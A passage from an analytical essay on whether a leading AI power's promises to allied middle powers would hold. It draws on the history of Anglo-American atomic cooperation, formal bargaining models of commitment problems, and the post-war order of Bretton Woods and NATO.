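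The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, then barred the U.S. government from giving other countries information on such matters as the production of explosive material. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the wartime promises when they passed it. Truman signed it on 1 August, and British scientists still at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, lost access to papers they had written themselves. According to another U.S. State Department record, the British diplomat Roger Makins suggested in 1947 that the United States might at least share information from before the Act, since the earlier commitments had applied until then.

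Britain's right of consent lasted a little longer. When Congress's atomic energy committee finally learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were angry that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper pressed the administration to remove the clause. Robert Lovett, then a senior diplomat, later recalled in a discussion recorded by the U.S. State Department that removing it became a main aim of the next negotiations.

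Britain had uranium to trade in those talks. Since July 1946 the two countries had been dividing new ore equally, and Britain was piling up far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new arrangement, the *modus vivendi*. The United States got most of the ore and was free of the British veto. Britain got technical exchange in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, and escaped the limits on its commercial use of atomic energy. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less in practice than Britain wanted, and named the McMahon Act as the obstacle.

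This was a poor return for the ore and the veto, but Britain could not hold out for long. The United States had abruptly ended its wartime aid in 1945, and Britain needed American support against the Soviet Union. The new deal was also informal, a weakness it shared with the old one. In a briefing kept in the U.S. State Department files, an American official recommended this format partly because it would not need the Senate's approval.

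### Britain's bomb and the agreement of 1958

British ministers had already begun to look for another source of leverage. In October 1946, after an unpleasant telephone call with the American secretary of state, the foreign secretary Ernest Bevin told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947. Lee explains that they wanted a weapon in case the United States proved unreliable, but also hoped that having one would persuade the Americans to cooperate again.

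Some American officials were alarmed. In 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, "discovered" that Britain was developing atomic weapons. Bush told the American defence secretary in *British Plutonium Production* that the British had not broken the January arrangement.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952. The partnership it had hoped for did not follow, partly because the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, a month later. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953, Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954, and Britain and the United States signed a limited agreement in 1955. Britain kept developing its own hydrogen bomb and successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957.

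By then the Americans had a new reason to want help. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and showed that its rockets might soon be able to reach American cities. Later that month President Eisenhower promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ask Congress to change the law. In the summer of 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons information with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. That July the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force.

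Neither Sputnik nor the British bomb alone would probably have been enough to restore the partnership. Britain had been an atomic power for five years before Sputnik without regaining it, and an ally with no weapons programme would not have qualified under the new law. Britain's weapons also gave Washington a reason to cooperate that had not existed in 1946. Lee notes that once Britain could build a bomb, the Americans wanted as much control as possible over how Britain might use it.

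Britain's recovery of the partnership offers only limited comfort to today's middle powers. The United States lost its atomic monopoly in 1949 and needed allies because the Soviet Union was catching up. A state with a decisive lead in AI would, by definition, have no rival able to put it under similar pressure. Britain also spent more than a decade making itself useful again, and a middle power might not have that long if AI advanced quickly.

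### Why the promises did not last

Historians have blamed the failure on the shift in power, the lack of legal backing and a series of spy scandals. The order of events helps to separate the effects of these three causes.

The shift in power came before the McMahon Act and before the Americans knew of any spies in the British project. Bush and Conant restricted the exchange in December 1942 because the Americans believed they could finish the bomb without much British help. A 2019 doctoral thesis by Geoffrey Skinner, which Lee discusses, calls it a myth that the McMahon Act was an unexpected break. Skinner argues that the United States had wanted a monopoly since the bomb began to look feasible, and that the Act made that policy law.

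British help was also worth less once the war was over. Lee concludes that without it the Americans would still have beaten Germany to the bomb, but might not have had a working weapon by August 1945. Britain therefore mainly saved the Americans time, which was valuable while they believed they were racing Germany but much less so in 1946, when no other country was close to a bomb. Allies who can help the United States stay a few months ahead of China in AI have the same kind of leverage, and could lose it if the race ended.

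The promises' legal weakness made them easier to abandon, but it was not why the United States first abandoned them. Truman had already refused to share plant designs in April 1946, more than three months before he signed the McMahon Act. The Act did more damage later, when presidents became more willing to cooperate but had to persuade Congress first. Churchill may have been unable to get more than an informal promise, because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and Congress would almost certainly have rejected a British veto over the bomb.

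In 1946, while Congress was considering the McMahon Act, the public learned that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, which made sharing with Britain much harder to defend. However, Groves and Anderson had already narrowed the promised cooperation in November 1945. The most damaging spy, Klaus Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, but he was exposed in 1950, two years after Britain gave up its veto. Wellerstein points out that Fuchs nevertheless proved Conant right about the risk to secrecy, so it would be unfair to treat the American concern as a mere excuse.

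### Was the deal worth making?

For about two years, the Quebec Agreement let British scientists work inside the American atomic bomb project. The British team at Los Alamos never had more than about 30 scientists, but six of them led research groups. One of the six, William Penney, later led the design of Britain's own bomb. When the United States stopped sharing information in 1946, Britain still had the knowledge these scientists had gained.

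The British scientists had gaps in their knowledge because Groves's restrictions had let many of them see only parts of the project, and Britain had to work out much of the metallurgy of plutonium for itself. Even so, it tested a bomb less than six years after deciding to build one. Its scientists would probably have managed eventually without Los Alamos, but their wartime experience made the job much easier.

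In return, Britain gave up its own wartime project and accepted American control over its commercial plans. It also lost some freedom to work with other countries. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised to share atomic information with France after the war in exchange for the use of French patents. They objected that this violated the Quebec Agreement, and Britain broke its promise to France. The clause on third parties thus constrained Britain, even though the United States abandoned the clause on consent when it became inconvenient. A middle power that accepts an exclusive AI deal could similarly be cut off from other partners if the leader later loses interest.

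Churchill would probably have got better terms by accepting Roosevelt's offer in October 1941. Britain was still ahead in research, and it might have avoided the commercial restrictions or gained access to the plutonium plants. It seems less likely that an earlier deal would have lasted longer, because the British already accepted that the full-scale factories would have to be in North America, and they would still have been relying on a personal promise from Roosevelt. Anderson's minute was therefore good advice about when to bargain, but following it sooner would not have solved the commitment problem.

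Britain's most lasting benefit was the experience its scientists gained while the deal was working. A middle power could seek similar protection in AI by having its researchers help train and test new models inside the leading laboratories. Access to a frontier model would protect it less, because using a model teaches people little about how to build one. American developers would have obvious reasons to resist hosting the researchers, including Conant's concern about secrecy, but the researchers could take much of what they learned home if the partnership ended.

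## A bargaining model of promises under shifting power

Britain and the United States both expected to gain from the Quebec Agreement, but American officials abandoned much of it once they needed Britain less. Political scientists have a model of why such deals fail even when neither side deceives or misunderstands the other. It also helps judge premise 4 of the closing-window argument, that a deal made now would still hold after the leader has pulled ahead.

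### The commitment problem

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. When they fail to reach one, it is often because each side hides or exaggerates its strength. But they can also fail when they know everything about each other, because at least one would later have a reason to break the settlement and no higher authority could stop it.

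Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish cheating later, but a gunslinger can't do this because the first betrayal would kill him.

The commitment problem also explains why a declining state might attack a rising one. In Fearon's account, it doesn't have to expect an attack later. It may simply fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised to show restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been able to demand more there, and Austria would have had to give way. Both governments could see this, so the promise wasn't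 worth proposing. (Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made Germany readier to risk one.)

The same logic applies to damaging steps short of war. Nobody expects Japan or the Netherlands to attack the United States over AI, but an ally could withhold a vital component or side with a rival to stop its position from getting worse.

### Powell's condition

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that the same mechanism underlies models of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and party politics. Two sides divide a stream of benefits over time, and neither can commit to a future division. Each can use its power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits. The share that each could lock in changes over time.

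Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition under which bargaining must break down. With L for the side whose power is rising (here, the leader) and A for the side whose power is falling (the ally), it is

*δM*<sub>L</sub>(*t*+1) − *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*)].

*B* is the total value of the benefits from period *t* onwards. *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) and *M*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) are what each side could secure by using its power in period *t*. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit received next period.

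Next period, L will be able to secure *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*+1) without A's consent, so it will not accept less. The most it can credibly offer A today is therefore the rest, *B* − *δM*<sub>L</sub>(*t*+1). If A could lock in more than that by acting now, no credible offer will satisfy it. Subtracting *M*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) from both sides of that inequality gives Powell's condition.

The left side measures how much L's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus, which is what the two parties together save by not using their power against each other. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is too large for the surplus to offset.

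Suppose that a war would destroy a fifth of what two states are fighting over, and that both care about the future almost as much as the present. Powell's condition then predicts war if the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. The same total rise need not cause war if it happens more slowly, because the rising state can compensate the other state in each period while it still has a reason to.

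### A two-period example

Suppose an ally's outside option is worth 30 now and 5 in the next period, after the leader has moved ahead. The units are arbitrary, and both sides value the two periods equally.

Suppose the leader promises the ally 20 in the second period. When that period comes, the ally would accept anything above 5, so the leader can keep 15 more for itself by breaking its word. The promise holds only if the leader would lose at least 15 in some other way by breaking it.

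Now suppose the ally can stop the shift by disrupting the leader's progress, which reduces the ally's total payoff by *d*. The ally's outside option then stays at 30 in both periods, so it ends up with 60 − *d*. The most the leader can credibly offer is *S*, the total available to divide in the first period, plus 5 in the second. If *d* is 10, disruption gives the ally 50. The deal therefore fails if *S* is 40, because the leader can offer only 45, but succeeds if *S* is 60, because the leader can offer 65.

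The failure at *S* = 40 is wasteful. If the second period is also worth 40, the two sides have 80 to share. Disruption leaves the ally with 50 and the leader with 20, and the other 10 is lost. Both would prefer a deal that gave the ally 55 and the leader 25. But the ally can receive at most 40 in the first period, so the leader would have to give it the other 15 in the second, when the leader has no reason to give more than 5.

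Several changes would rescue the deal:

| Change to the case with *S* = 40 and *d* = 10 | Ally's payoff from disruption | Leader's best credible offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Disruption |
| The leader can pay up to 60 now | 50 | 60 + 5 = 65 | Deal |
| Breaking a promise costs the leader 15 | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Deal |
| The ally's outside option falls only to 15 | 50 | 40 + 15 = 55 | Deal |
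| Disruption costs the ally 20 | 40 | 40 + 5 = 45 | Deal |

The ally accepts in the last row because its threat has become weaker, so the result should not reassure it. An ally that can't disrupt the leader at all has only its outside options, worth 30 + 5 = 35. The leader can then get its agreement by offering 35 instead of 50.

Most middle powers are probably closer to that position. One country's embargo might delay the leader without stopping the shift in power between them. For such a country, the commitment problem will probably lead to a poor bargain rather than a dramatic breakdown.

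### Payment now, assets and a slower shift

The example supports taking payment early. If *S* is 60, the leader can pay the full 50 in the first period, so the ally doesn't have to rely on a later promise.

The model also implies that assets are better than promises, provided the leader can't easily take them back. Chips in a data centre on the ally's own soil are secure in this sense, at least until they are out of date. So are the skills of researchers who have come home, as Britain found after 1946. A share in an American AI company is less secure, because its value depends on American law. Remote access to a model is even less secure, because the developer can cut it off.

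An ally that must rely on the leader's promises can try to give the leader more to lose by breaking them. For example, the leader might let the ally hold something valuable, which the leader would forfeit by cheating. Engineers have also proposed technical ways to enforce such promises.

The remaining option is to slow the shift. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength, which would reassure the other side more than a promise not to use that strength against it. In Chadefaux's basic model, which also has two periods, states that can bargain over the sources of their power never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

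Chadefaux's best example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States had the money to outbuild the British fleet and had announced that it would build a navy "second to none". It agreed to limits instead, and the treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The limits held for more than a decade, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

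An AI version would be harder to arrange, because much of a laboratory's strength is in its methods and its staff's experience, which can't be counted as easily as warships. Chadefaux concedes that states usually can't hand over knowledge or training, but argues that these are of little use without material resources. That is a fair point about AI too, since even excellent researchers need chips.

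Rivals outside the deal are a bigger obstacle. In another of Chadefaux's models, a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker relative to a third country, so it may prefer conflict with the neighbour to weakening itself. The United States would face the same difficulty with China if it slowed its AI development to reassure Japan or Britain.

Great powers can also reassure each other by taking from a weaker state. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia, Austria and Prussia restored the balance by each taking part of Poland. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore not necessarily protect a middle power.

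### Selling the source of one's own leverage

The shift in power in Powell's condition can come from outside the bargain, but an ally may instead cause it by what it gives up in the bargain. Finland faced this risk in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns worried less about losing the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them. They refused, and the Soviet Union attacked.

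In Fearon's (1996) model, presented in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, war never occurs if each small concession of territory makes the other side only slightly stronger. The stronger state demands as much as the weaker one will concede without fighting, then does the same in the next period. These "salami tactics" can stop at a stable division if extra territory adds little to military strength. If it adds a lot, the initially weaker state may lose nearly everything without ever reaching a point where fighting is worthwhile.

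This result is more worrying for AI than the breakdown of a single negotiation. An ally that moves its chipmaking to the United States one factory at a time could lose its leverage through a series of reasonable decisions, because each factory might bring subsidies and goodwill worth more than the small amount of leverage lost. The ally should therefore judge each transfer as part of the whole series and decide in advance what it won't transfer.

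A sudden jump in power changes the result. In Fearon's model, war can follow if a small concession, such as control of a mountain pass, gives the other side a large advantage. Powell showed that the jump has to be fairly big once the model assumes that fighting destroys a share of the benefits. If fighting destroys a tenth of them, only a jump of at least 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is sure to cause war. A month's shipment of chips is unlikely to shift power that much, but the complete know-how for making a machine that only one country can build might.

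### When nobody can see the shift coming

These models assume that both sides know how power will change. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in a 2014 paper, discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. They argued that the largest and fastest shifts usually come from deliberate investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival could always detect the programme in time, the threat of attack would leave the state little reason to start it. The danger arises when a state might finish in secret. Its rival may then attack on ambiguous evidence, as the United States did in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear programme.

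An ally watching American AI development is in a similar position. It can estimate how many chips a company has bought more easily than how close the company's researchers are to a breakthrough. In the two-period example, let *q* be the ally's estimate of the chance that its outside option will fall from 30 to 5. If the option doesn't fall, the ally can still insist on 30 in the second period. With *S* = 40 and *d* = 10, the leader's best offer is worth 40 + 30 − 25*q*, which is better than disruption as long as *q* is below 80 per cent.

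Doubt therefore makes a deal easier to reach, but the ally may be signing because it has underestimated the danger. An ally that overestimates the danger may disrupt a leader who was never going to pull ahead, and end up with 50 when its outside options alone would have given it 60. Both sides have a reason to reduce these errors. A leader that lets allies see what its developers are building gives up some secrecy but lowers the risk that an ally will act on a false alarm.

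### Agreeing before the winner is known

Uncertainty about who will win may also make the leader more willing to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call this a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. They suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever built superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guarantee of 20 per cent of all power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to make this trade.

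A guaranteed 20 per cent share of power and a 20 per cent chance of total power have the same average value, so the argument depends on how much a government dislikes risk. If it values a share of power at the square root of that share, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble only 0.2. A favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning would then accept a guaranteed 64 per cent, and its rival would accept as little as 4 per cent. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gave the rival between 4 and 36 per cent. If the favourite's chance rose to 95 per cent, it would give up no more than about 10 per cent, and if it were certain to win, it would give up nothing. But a ruler who cared only about total control might refuse a deal even when the chance of winning was 80 per cent.

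Most middle powers aren't contenders in this race, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. The United States might give China something in return for insurance against losing, because China could win. Japan or the Netherlands can't offer the same insurance, since neither is likely to win and decide how to divide the gains.

An ally that can affect the leader's odds of winning can also bargain with that influence. Suppose its chips would raise the American chance of winning from 70 to 80 per cent. A leader that cared only about the average result could offer up to an eighth of the prize for the chips, because seven-eighths of the prize at 80 per cent odds is worth as much as the whole prize at 70. But if the leader hands over that share only after it wins, the ally is again relying on a promise that the leader has no reason to keep.

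Allies might also benefit from agreements that others make for their own protection. Washington could insist that a deal with Beijing cover its allies, because it wouldn't want them under Chinese control if China won. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nearly all Americans might now support rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize power at home. Such rules could make a future American government less dangerous to other countries, though a government can respect its own citizens' rights and still bully foreigners.

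The veil of ignorance explains why contenders might sign, but the winner would still have to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very challenging. One reason for hope, they say, is that superintelligence might create so much wealth that sharing it would cost the winner little. In the two-period example, a leader with thousands of units to spend might not bother to cheat an ally out of 15. Abundance would do less to make promises of restraint credible, because a state can't dominate others and leave them equally powerful.

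### Can an early deal bind a hegemon?

Someone has to impose the penalty for breaking a promise. The ally might retaliate, for example, or other countries might refuse to trade. A state with a decisive lead could, by definition, get its way despite their opposition. In the two-period example, the penalty would fall to zero just as the ally's outside option fell to 5, so the ally would get 5 whether or not it had signed an agreement.

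Early promises therefore seem to serve little purpose. If the leader never gains a decisive lead, its allies will keep some leverage to defend themselves with. If it does gain one, the promises will fail, and any ally that gave up real assets in return will be worse off for having believed them.

The objection holds for a truly decisive lead, but it doesn't address the large range of outcomes short of one. The leader could get far enough ahead to reduce its allies' leverage while still having something to lose by cheating them. Suppose an ally sees a 40 per cent chance of that outcome, in which the promise would bring it 20 instead of 5. If the promise makes no difference in other outcomes, it is worth 6 today (40 per cent of 15). The ally should be willing to give up something for it, but much less than its face value.

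Reputation is one reason a leader might keep its word in that middle range, because a state that cheats one partner will find it harder to make deals with others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations if members couldn't enforce an agreement by shutting down each other's computing. Reputation matters more if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, but Finke calls it uncertain whether they would. A leader that could make everything it needed at home would have much less reason to care what its former partners thought.

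*Domestic law* differs from the other constraints because a lead over foreign countries doesn't automatically remove it. An American president with the world's best AI would still face Congress and the courts, unless AI had weakened them too. But Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the causes of commitment problems. A statute can delay a policy change and force its supporters to argue for it in public, but it can't stop a determined later majority. Citizens of allied countries have no vote on the change.

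International law usually offers a way out as well. Finke notes that treaties often let members withdraw after giving notice, and recommends a four-month period for an AI agreement, based partly on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Four months' warning wouldn't stop a hegemon, but it would give allies a last chance to use whatever leverage they still had. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes also withdraw because of a fundamental change in circumstances, but generally only if the parties did not foresee it. Allies could make that excuse harder to use by writing the possibility of a decisive lead into the agreement. (The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.)

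*Repeated dealing* does less to sustain cooperation when power is shifting. Powell describes a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which two parties take turns in office and can either leave each other's policies alone or overturn them. Suppose having both parties' policies in force is worth 0.7 to each, and having only its own is worth 1. If each holds office half the time, both do better by cooperating, because constant reversals would give them an average of 0.5. A party that expects to govern nine-tenths of the time would get 0.9 from reversals and has no reason to cooperate, because the weaker party won't be in power often enough to punish it.

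Caring more about the future can make bargaining more likely to break down. In Fearon's 1995 model, the declining state attacks if *δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *δ*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, *c* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and *δ* is the value of the next period relative to the current one. Suppose those chances are 50 and 70 per cent, and the war costs the declining state as much as one period's benefits. The declining state does not attack if *δ* is 0.5, but it does if *δ* is 0.9, because it then gives more weight to the later periods, when it would be weaker.

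*Benefits already received* are the best answer to the objection, because they don't depend on the leader's later behaviour. A country that has used frontier AI to modernise its hospitals and train its workers keeps those gains even if the leader later cuts it off. If the gains exceed what the country gave up, the deal was worth making, however briefly it lasted.

That answer works for access to AI and a share of its economic gains, since the leader can deliver at least part of both in advance. But it can't deliver future freedom from coercion in advance, so an ally that wants restraint has to keep some means of resisting the leader.

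## The post-war settlement and institutional binding

In 1945 the United States could have overruled its allies on most questions. Yet over the next few years it joined organisations and signed treaties that limited how it could use its power. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that it did this in its own interest. If so, a state with a large lead in AI might also accept limits, and the commitment problem would be less serious for its allies than the bargaining models predict.

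### Why a strong state might limit itself

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) starts from the choice facing a state that has just won a great war. It can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. The winner can calm those fears through *institutional binding*, which means accepting rules and organisations that limit how it can use its power later and that are hard to leave.

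In return, weaker states cooperate willingly, so the leader needs fewer resources to enforce its wishes. Rules written at the height of its power also keep favouring it after that power declines. Ikenberry describes such a leader as "sitting on a declining power base" (quoted in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002). Weaker states gain because being weak now harms them less. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winner can't take everything.

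Ikenberry expects more binding when the gap in power is wide, because the leader can then give up short-term gains and weaker states want protection more. He also expects more of it among democracies. In 1815 Britain's partners included Russia, and the tsar's foreign policy was too personal and erratic to allow a general security guarantee. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and Ikenberry blames the settlement's failure largely on President Wilson's stubbornness and American mistakes. *Pushing Restraint*, a sceptical review in The National Interest, replies that the United States had demobilised so quickly that its real power in 1919 was less than the theory assumes.

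Democracy helps because outsiders can see what a democratic government is planning and try to influence it. Ikenberry's *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (2001) points to the American press, party competition and separation of powers, which make sudden policy changes harder, and to allied officials' access to Washington.

This condition is harder to meet in AI, where private companies do much of the work and governments may classify what they do with it. An open political system doesn't always protect allies. An independent Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American atomic research.

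### Bretton Woods and the British loan

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, to agree on monetary rules for the post-war world. John Maynard Keynes negotiated for Britain, which would end the war deeply in debt, and Harry Dexter White for the United States, which would be the main creditor.

Keynes had proposed a clearing union in which countries with trade deficits could run overdrafts totalling about $26 billion, while countries with large surpluses would pay charges on them. The United States might have had to extend up to $23 billion in credit. White preferred a fund of at least $5 billion. Countries would contribute to it and could borrow from it within limits, which capped what the United States could lose.

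The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was much closer to White's plan. Its members were to contribute $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States. Britain did win some protection for debtors:

- Countries could devalue to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium" in their trade.
- They could keep controls on movements of capital.
- They had a transition of about five years before they were expected to lift restrictions on payments for trade.
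- They could restrict purchases from a country whose currency the Fund had declared scarce. Everyone understood that this meant the dollar, but the Fund never used the clause.

Each member received 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the contribution it was assigned. Under the quotas agreed at Bretton Woods, the United States had 28 per cent of the votes and Britain 13 per cent. Changing quotas or amending the rules required 80 per cent, so the United States could block such changes on its own. Britain needed partners, but with Canada, India, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand it would have had about 25 per cent, enough to block them too.

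The American share of the votes has since fallen by more than a third, to about 16.5 per cent. The United States still has a veto because members raised the threshold for the most important decisions from 80 to 85 per cent. This only partly fits Ikenberry's theory. The United States kept its veto as its share fell, but it needed the other members to agree to change the original rule.

Britain soon lost part of what Keynes had won. When American wartime aid stopped in 1945, Britain needed dollars to pay for imports, and Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift or an interest-free loan. In December he signed for a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable over 50 years. Ikenberry considers the loan perhaps the Truman administration's most overt attempt to exchange aid for policy concessions. Britain had to start letting foreigners convert the pounds they earned from trade into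 dollars within a year of the agreement taking effect, which overrode the longer transition it had secured at Bretton Woods.

In the same way, an ally of the leading AI state could help negotiate good rules for everyone, then give them up in a separate deal because it urgently needed chips or access to a model.

Convertibility began on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to exchange them, and Britain suspended convertibility on 20 August, having used up much of the loan. Washington did not force Britain to resume it. By then American officials had a new reason to help. In a mid-1947 study quoted by Ikenberry, the CIA concluded that the greatest danger to American security was economic collapse in Western Europe, because it could bring Communists to power. From 1948 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants.

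Western Europe thus got better financial terms in 1948 than Britain had in 1945, although it was still weak and the United States was still far ahead. The terms improved because the United States now had more to lose if its allies failed. The improvement also depended on a rival, the Soviet Union, that could gain from Europe's collapse. Britain would have done better to wait, but it could hardly have paid for its imports in the meantime.

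### What the allies won in NATO

Western European governments wanted a firm promise of American military help. In the Brussels Treaty of March 1948, five of them had already promised to give any member attacked in Europe all the military aid in their power. That treaty was to last 50 years.

The North Atlantic Treaty, which 12 countries signed on 4 April 1949, is looser. Under Article 5, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member responds with "such action as it deems necessary". Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, which preserved Congress's say over going to war. Article 13 lets a member leave on one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for 20 years.

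Even so, this was the first peacetime military alliance the United States had joined outside the Western Hemisphere. Europe's main fear was abandonment, and the treaty greatly reduced it. American troops probably reassured Europeans more than the treaty's wording did. When President Truman sent four more divisions in 1951, any Soviet attack became much more likely to kill Americans, which made it harder for Washington to stay out of the war.

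The treaty did much less to restrain the United States. As Ikenberry acknowledges in *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003), the Americans kept the right to use force unilaterally elsewhere, and the actual limits on their policy were "minimal". Currency convertibility and open trade were already in their economic interest.

Washington offered less in East Asia, where it signed separate security pacts with Japan, South Korea and others instead of creating an Asian NATO. Ikenberry argues that this was because the United States was even more dominant there and wanted less from the region. In Europe, it needed governments to rebuild, unite and accept a rearmed West Germany, so it had to bargain.

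The comparison between Europe and Asia doesn't support the idea that weakness alone persuades a leading state to accept limits. Asian governments had at least as much reason to fear American dominance as European ones did, but Europe obtained more because it had more to offer. Washington might again prefer separate pacts on AI, though it has also formed Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains.

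### How well the rules held

Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 those governments held far more dollars than American gold could cover. On 15 August President Nixon suspended the exchange without consulting allies. He also put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports to force other countries to revalue their currencies. They agreed in December, and the main currencies were floating by 1973.

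The promise had lasted about 25 years and helped Western Europe and Japan rebuild, but it failed when keeping it became expensive. The allies could do little to punish the United States because they relied on its troops. Ikenberry notes that in the 1960s most of them had kept holding dollars partly because they feared a currency collapse would lead the United States to withdraw those troops.

More recent exits have been easier, because most of the treaties allow them:

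| Commitment | American exit | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 June 2002 | Six months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 2 August 2019 | Six months |
| Open Skies Treaty | 22 November 2020 | Six months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 4 November 2020; rejoined 19 February 2021; left again 27 January 2026 | One year |

The United States was also due to leave the World Health Organization on 22 January 2026, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper.

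On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 more organisations, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it. The memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the UN climate convention, the International Law Commission and the International Cotton Advisory Committee, among others. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

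The count of 66 exaggerates the break in one respect, since the list doesn't include NATO, the IMF, the World Bank or the World Trade Organization (WTO), the institutions that matter most to Ikenberry's theory. But a leader can weaken an organisation without leaving it. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, leaving it unable to hear cases from December 2019. A government that lost a trade dispute could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

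### Realist objections and Ikenberry's replies

Realists, who explain international politics mainly through power, doubt that institutions bound the United States after the war. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), praised Ikenberry's book as a "hugely successful first step" but was sceptical of its central idea. In his view, an institution that a strong state controls can bind only weaker members, while one it doesn't control is too weak to bind it. On this view, Western allies stayed close to the United States after the Cold War because they trusted its intentions, and the institutions lasted because relations were already good.

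Henry Nau added in the 2002 exchange that, by Ikenberry's own account, the main explanations are the size of the power gap and the presence of democracy. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, accepts that institutions constrain states in the short term, because rebuilding an alliance or trade system takes substantial resources. Over a longer period, a powerful enough state may be able to change the rules.

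Ikenberry agrees that strong states have often ignored rules that didn't suit them, but argues that realists underestimate the disadvantages of acting alone. In 2002 the Bush administration took its case against Iraq to the UN Security Council, which suggests that it valued international approval. It then invaded without explicit authorisation, so the Council affected how Washington argued for the war but didn't stop it.

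Ikenberry also argues that breaking rules can lead to new ones, citing the end of the dollar's link to gold. The G-8 summits of leading economies did grow out of the economic turmoil of the 1970s, but the IMF, which Ikenberry also credits to the end of the gold link, already existed. The summits gave allies a new place to argue their case, though only after Washington had acted.

Robert Jervis takes a position between the two. He finds Schweller more convincing about the moment of decision, when a great power will do what it thinks its interests require. But years of working through an institution can change what officials want and are able to do. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO had given it security and a role in nuclear planning. Trade agreements likewise created exporters who lobbied for more trade.

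Schweller suggested a test of whether institutions gradually change what states want. If they do, members should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. The American exits since 2002 are evidence against this effect. However, the United States also has more commitments to break, since the number of multilateral treaties in force for it rose from roughly 150 in 1950 to nearly 600 in 2000. Scholars also still disagree about how far American power has declined.

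In 2003 Ikenberry thought that a few determined officials could damage the post-war order but that elections would make it hard for them to keep doing so. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he described the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on that order. Voters then returned Trump to office in 2024, which weakens the case for relying on elections to restore restraint.

### A leader that expects to rise

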